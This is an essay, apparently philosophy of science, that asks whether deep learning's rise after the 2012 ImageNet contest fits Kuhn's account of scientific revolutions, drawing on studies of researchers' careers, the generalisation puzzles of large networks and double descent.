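### The ImageNet contest

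ImageNet is a database of over 14 million labelled pictures, and from 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest in sorting pictures into 1,000 classes. A program could offer five labels for each picture and made an error only if all five were wrong. Nobody entered a deep network in the first two years, when the best error rate was 25.8 per cent. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, entered AlexNet, which had an error rate of 16.4 per cent, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's.

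By 2014 nearly every entry was a deep network. Industry responded just as quickly. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence recalls in *machine learning futures 2* (2016) that the three winners soon formed a company, which Google bought, and that around the same time Facebook recruited a deep learning specialist from Google.

Dotan and Milli think that success in one contest, ImageNet, cannot explain a change as large as the shift to deep networks. Between May 2011 and September 2012, Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland had won four computer vision contests with deep networks, and few people outside the speciality paid much attention. Deep networks were also still poor at causal and logical reasoning. So researchers must have had some reason to give ImageNet more weight than the earlier contests or these weaknesses.

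One reason was the size of the ImageNet contest. The best-established earlier contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 classes and 19,737 pictures in 2010, while ImageNet had 1,000 classes and 1,461,406 pictures. When ImageNet's creators described the database in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would try to recognise thousands of kinds of object before programs could recognise even one well. After 2012 many researchers took the value of large data sets for granted. The computing power used for leading results doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards.

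Deep networks do best when data and computing power are plentiful, but several rival methods do better than deep networks when they are scarce. Dotan and Milli therefore argue that as researchers adopted deep learning, they also adopted the conditions that favor it. Someone could reject those conditions. A hospital with only 200 patients' records needs a method that works with that few, and a person worried about privacy may object to collecting more. Dotan and Milli conclude that model-types are incommensurable in their standards, although supporters of different model-types do not speak different languages or live in different worlds.

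One reply is that AlexNet won on its rivals' own benchmark. The organisers had set the task, the classes and the measure of error before any deep network took part, and programs with hand-designed features had won twice under the same rules. AlexNet's rivals could use the same million pictures, and they did not have to change their standards to see that they had lost. By contrast, a follower of Descartes could accept all of Newton's calculations and still reject his theory because it lacked a mechanism.

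Later work on PASCAL VOC offers a better test, because that benchmark was older and had much less data. In 2014 Ross Girshick and three colleagues at Berkeley used a deep network to locate objects in the benchmark's pictures, and improved on the best previous score by more than 30 per cent. Deep learning could therefore win on a smaller benchmark too, but they had first trained their network on ImageNet and then adjusted it to the new task, so the result also depended on the large data set.

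The reply refutes the suggestion that supporters of deep learning had changed the rules to win. Dotan and Milli can still make the more limited claim that success with images did not oblige people in other fields to expect the same success, or to treat data and computing power as free. Researchers made that further judgement partly out of hope, much as Kuhn said early converts do. Their hope proved well founded in translation and speech and, after the shift to Transformers, in many other areas.

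Dotan and Milli also argue that the new standards carry political values, because relying on large computers and data sets favours rich companies, uses a lot of energy and encourages surveillance. These are real consequences of adopting the standards, but they do not explain why researchers adopted them. For example, a student who switched to neural networks in 2013 because they made fewer mistakes helped large companies even if she did not intend to.

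### What happened to the researchers

If there was a revolution, some researchers should have resisted it and suffered for it. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao and Li (2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at either of the two leading machine-learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. They scored each researcher's persistence from 0 to 100 by comparing the wording of that person's latest and earlier papers.

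After 2013, ten extra points of persistence were associated with a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower, among researchers with similar collaborators and similar recent records. There was no such penalty before 2013. Persistent researchers published slightly more papers both before and after 2013. Previously successful researchers and those in long-established teams were slower to change topics. But Bao and Li found no strong evidence that influence declined with a researcher's years in the field, which is further evidence against Planck's principle.

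The penalty for persistence was small, and the full model explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in citation rank. The measure also does not distinguish people who kept to the old methods from those who had always worked on neural networks, since both would score as persistent. Bao and Li report that high impact in one year tended to precede lower impact in the next, and infer that influence passed to other people. But they compared each researcher with his or her own twenty-year average, and an unusually good year is likely to precede a more ordinary one even when the field is not changing.

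Their evidence about conferences is more informative. In 2013 pioneers of deep learning founded their own conference, as we would expect from Kuhn's later theory of specialties. But the two older conferences did not become a separate specialty. The topics at all three grew more similar, and topics that had been specific to the new conference became steadily more common at the older two. The older community seems to have adopted the new methods rather than split over them.

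### Whether anomalies drove the change

There is little sign that a failure shook confidence in the older methods before 2012, although Kuhn's account would lead one to expect one. Programs with hand-designed features still made many mistakes, but they were improving, and nobody had shown that the improvement had to end. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, who became the best-known advocates of deep learning, wrote in 2015 that until the contest, most researchers in computer vision and machine learning had largely abandoned the type of network behind AlexNet. Bao and Li likewise write that the mainstream did not anticipate the shift.

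Benchmarks may help explain why researchers could abandon the older methods as soon as they had something better, without first losing faith in them. Astronomers could recognise Mercury's orbit as an anomaly because Newton's theory gave an exact figure for it. No theory implied that a program should misclassify 10 per cent of ImageNet, so an error rate of 25.8 per cent did not contradict anything and was only a score to improve on.

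Statisticians had good theoretical reasons to expect that neural networks, with their very many adjustable parameters, would predict new cases badly. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* cites a 1992 article that judged the networks of the time inadequate for hard problems. If deep learning has an anomaly, it is that networks with so many parameters often predict new cases well.

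### Networks that memorise and still generalise

In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues trained networks on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, after replacing the correct labels with random ones. A network with about 1.6 million weights learned every label, but it classified only about 10 per cent of new pictures correctly, the rate expected from guessing. The same network, trained on the correct labels without any of the usual precautions against memorising, classified about 86 per cent of new pictures correctly. It evidently had the capacity to memorise every label, yet it learned something general when the labels were correct.

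A simple theorem shows why this was puzzling. Suppose that training selects one rule from a set of |H| possible rules, using n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

If each of the 1.6 million weights takes up 8 bits, there are 2 to the power of 12.8 million possible networks, and ln|H| is about 8.9 million. With n = 50,000 the last term is about 9.4. An error rate cannot be more than 1, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the network either to succeed or to fail.

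In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and three colleagues drew attention to a related effect, which they named double descent. As a model gets larger, its error on new data first falls and then rises, which is the textbook pattern, and peaks when the model is just large enough to fit every training example. If the model grows further, the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Roughly, a model at the peak has only one way to fit all the examples, and that fit may swing wildly between them. A much larger model can fit them in many ways, and common training methods tend to find a smooth one. Marco Loog and colleagues later traced such curves back to a 1989 paper. Few people had paid attention to them, as Kuhn would expect when an odd result has no bearing on what a community is trying to do.

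Andrew Gordon Wilson, a computer scientist at New York University, replied in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that existing theory can explain these effects, and that simpler models show them too. His main idea is that a model can allow every possible rule but give simple ones more weight. One can then replace ln|H| in the theorem with ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the weight one gives the rule h before seeing the data. One natural choice gives a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ to a rule that takes k bits to write down.

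If the network trained on correct labels could be compressed to 5,000 bits, the last term would be about 0.19 with δ = 0.05, so the true error would very probably be no more than 19 percentage points above the training error. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels must hold at least as much information as the labels do, about 166,000 bits. The last term is then more than 1, so the formula gives no guarantee for this network, although both networks have 1.6 million weights.

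If Wilson is right, the anomaly resembles the earlier one in the speed of sound, which physicists removed without giving up Newton's mechanics. On his account, theorists had counted the rules a network could express when they should have asked how simple the chosen rule was. That seems the better reading of the random-label experiment. But the formula doesn't explain why training so often produces compressible networks, though it does explain why such networks will do well on new data. Wilson himself regards some features of deep learning as distinctive, including its ability to learn its own representations of data.

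This puzzle cannot have caused the change of 2012, because researchers discussed it widely only after they had adopted the networks that raised it. Early quantum theory developed in a similar order, with physicists recognising the difficulty only after Planck had found his successful formula.

### Success without an agreed theory

The 2022 paper *Paradigmatic Revolutions in Computer Vision* argues that current deep learning methods cannot fully constitute a paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, for computer vision. Kuhn's four conditions for a mature field partly support this conclusion, because vision researchers have most trouble meeting the one that requires a theory behind their methods. But AlexNet was plainly an exemplar, since researchers copied its design and applied it to new problems. Deep learning gave the field a new exemplar more clearly than a complete disciplinary matrix.

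Theory has not caught up since. Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, writes that AI has achieved extraordinary capabilities without many of the foundations of a mature science, largely through trial and improvement guided by performance. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, complains that machine-learning research has split between people who build large systems to raise benchmark scores, often without finding out why a change helped, and people who prove theorems about idealised networks, often without saying what to expect in a real one.

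Diaz-Rodriguez wants researchers to start from an idea about how networks work, derive a pattern it implies, and design an experiment to look for that pattern. One of his examples starts from a theorem that infinitely wide networks behave like a much simpler, linear model during training. If this carries over to real networks, they should follow the linear model early in training, follow it more closely the wider they are, and depart from it as they learn new features. Experiments have found the early agreement. Unlike a leaderboard ranking, this kind of work gives researchers a definite expectation that results can contradict.
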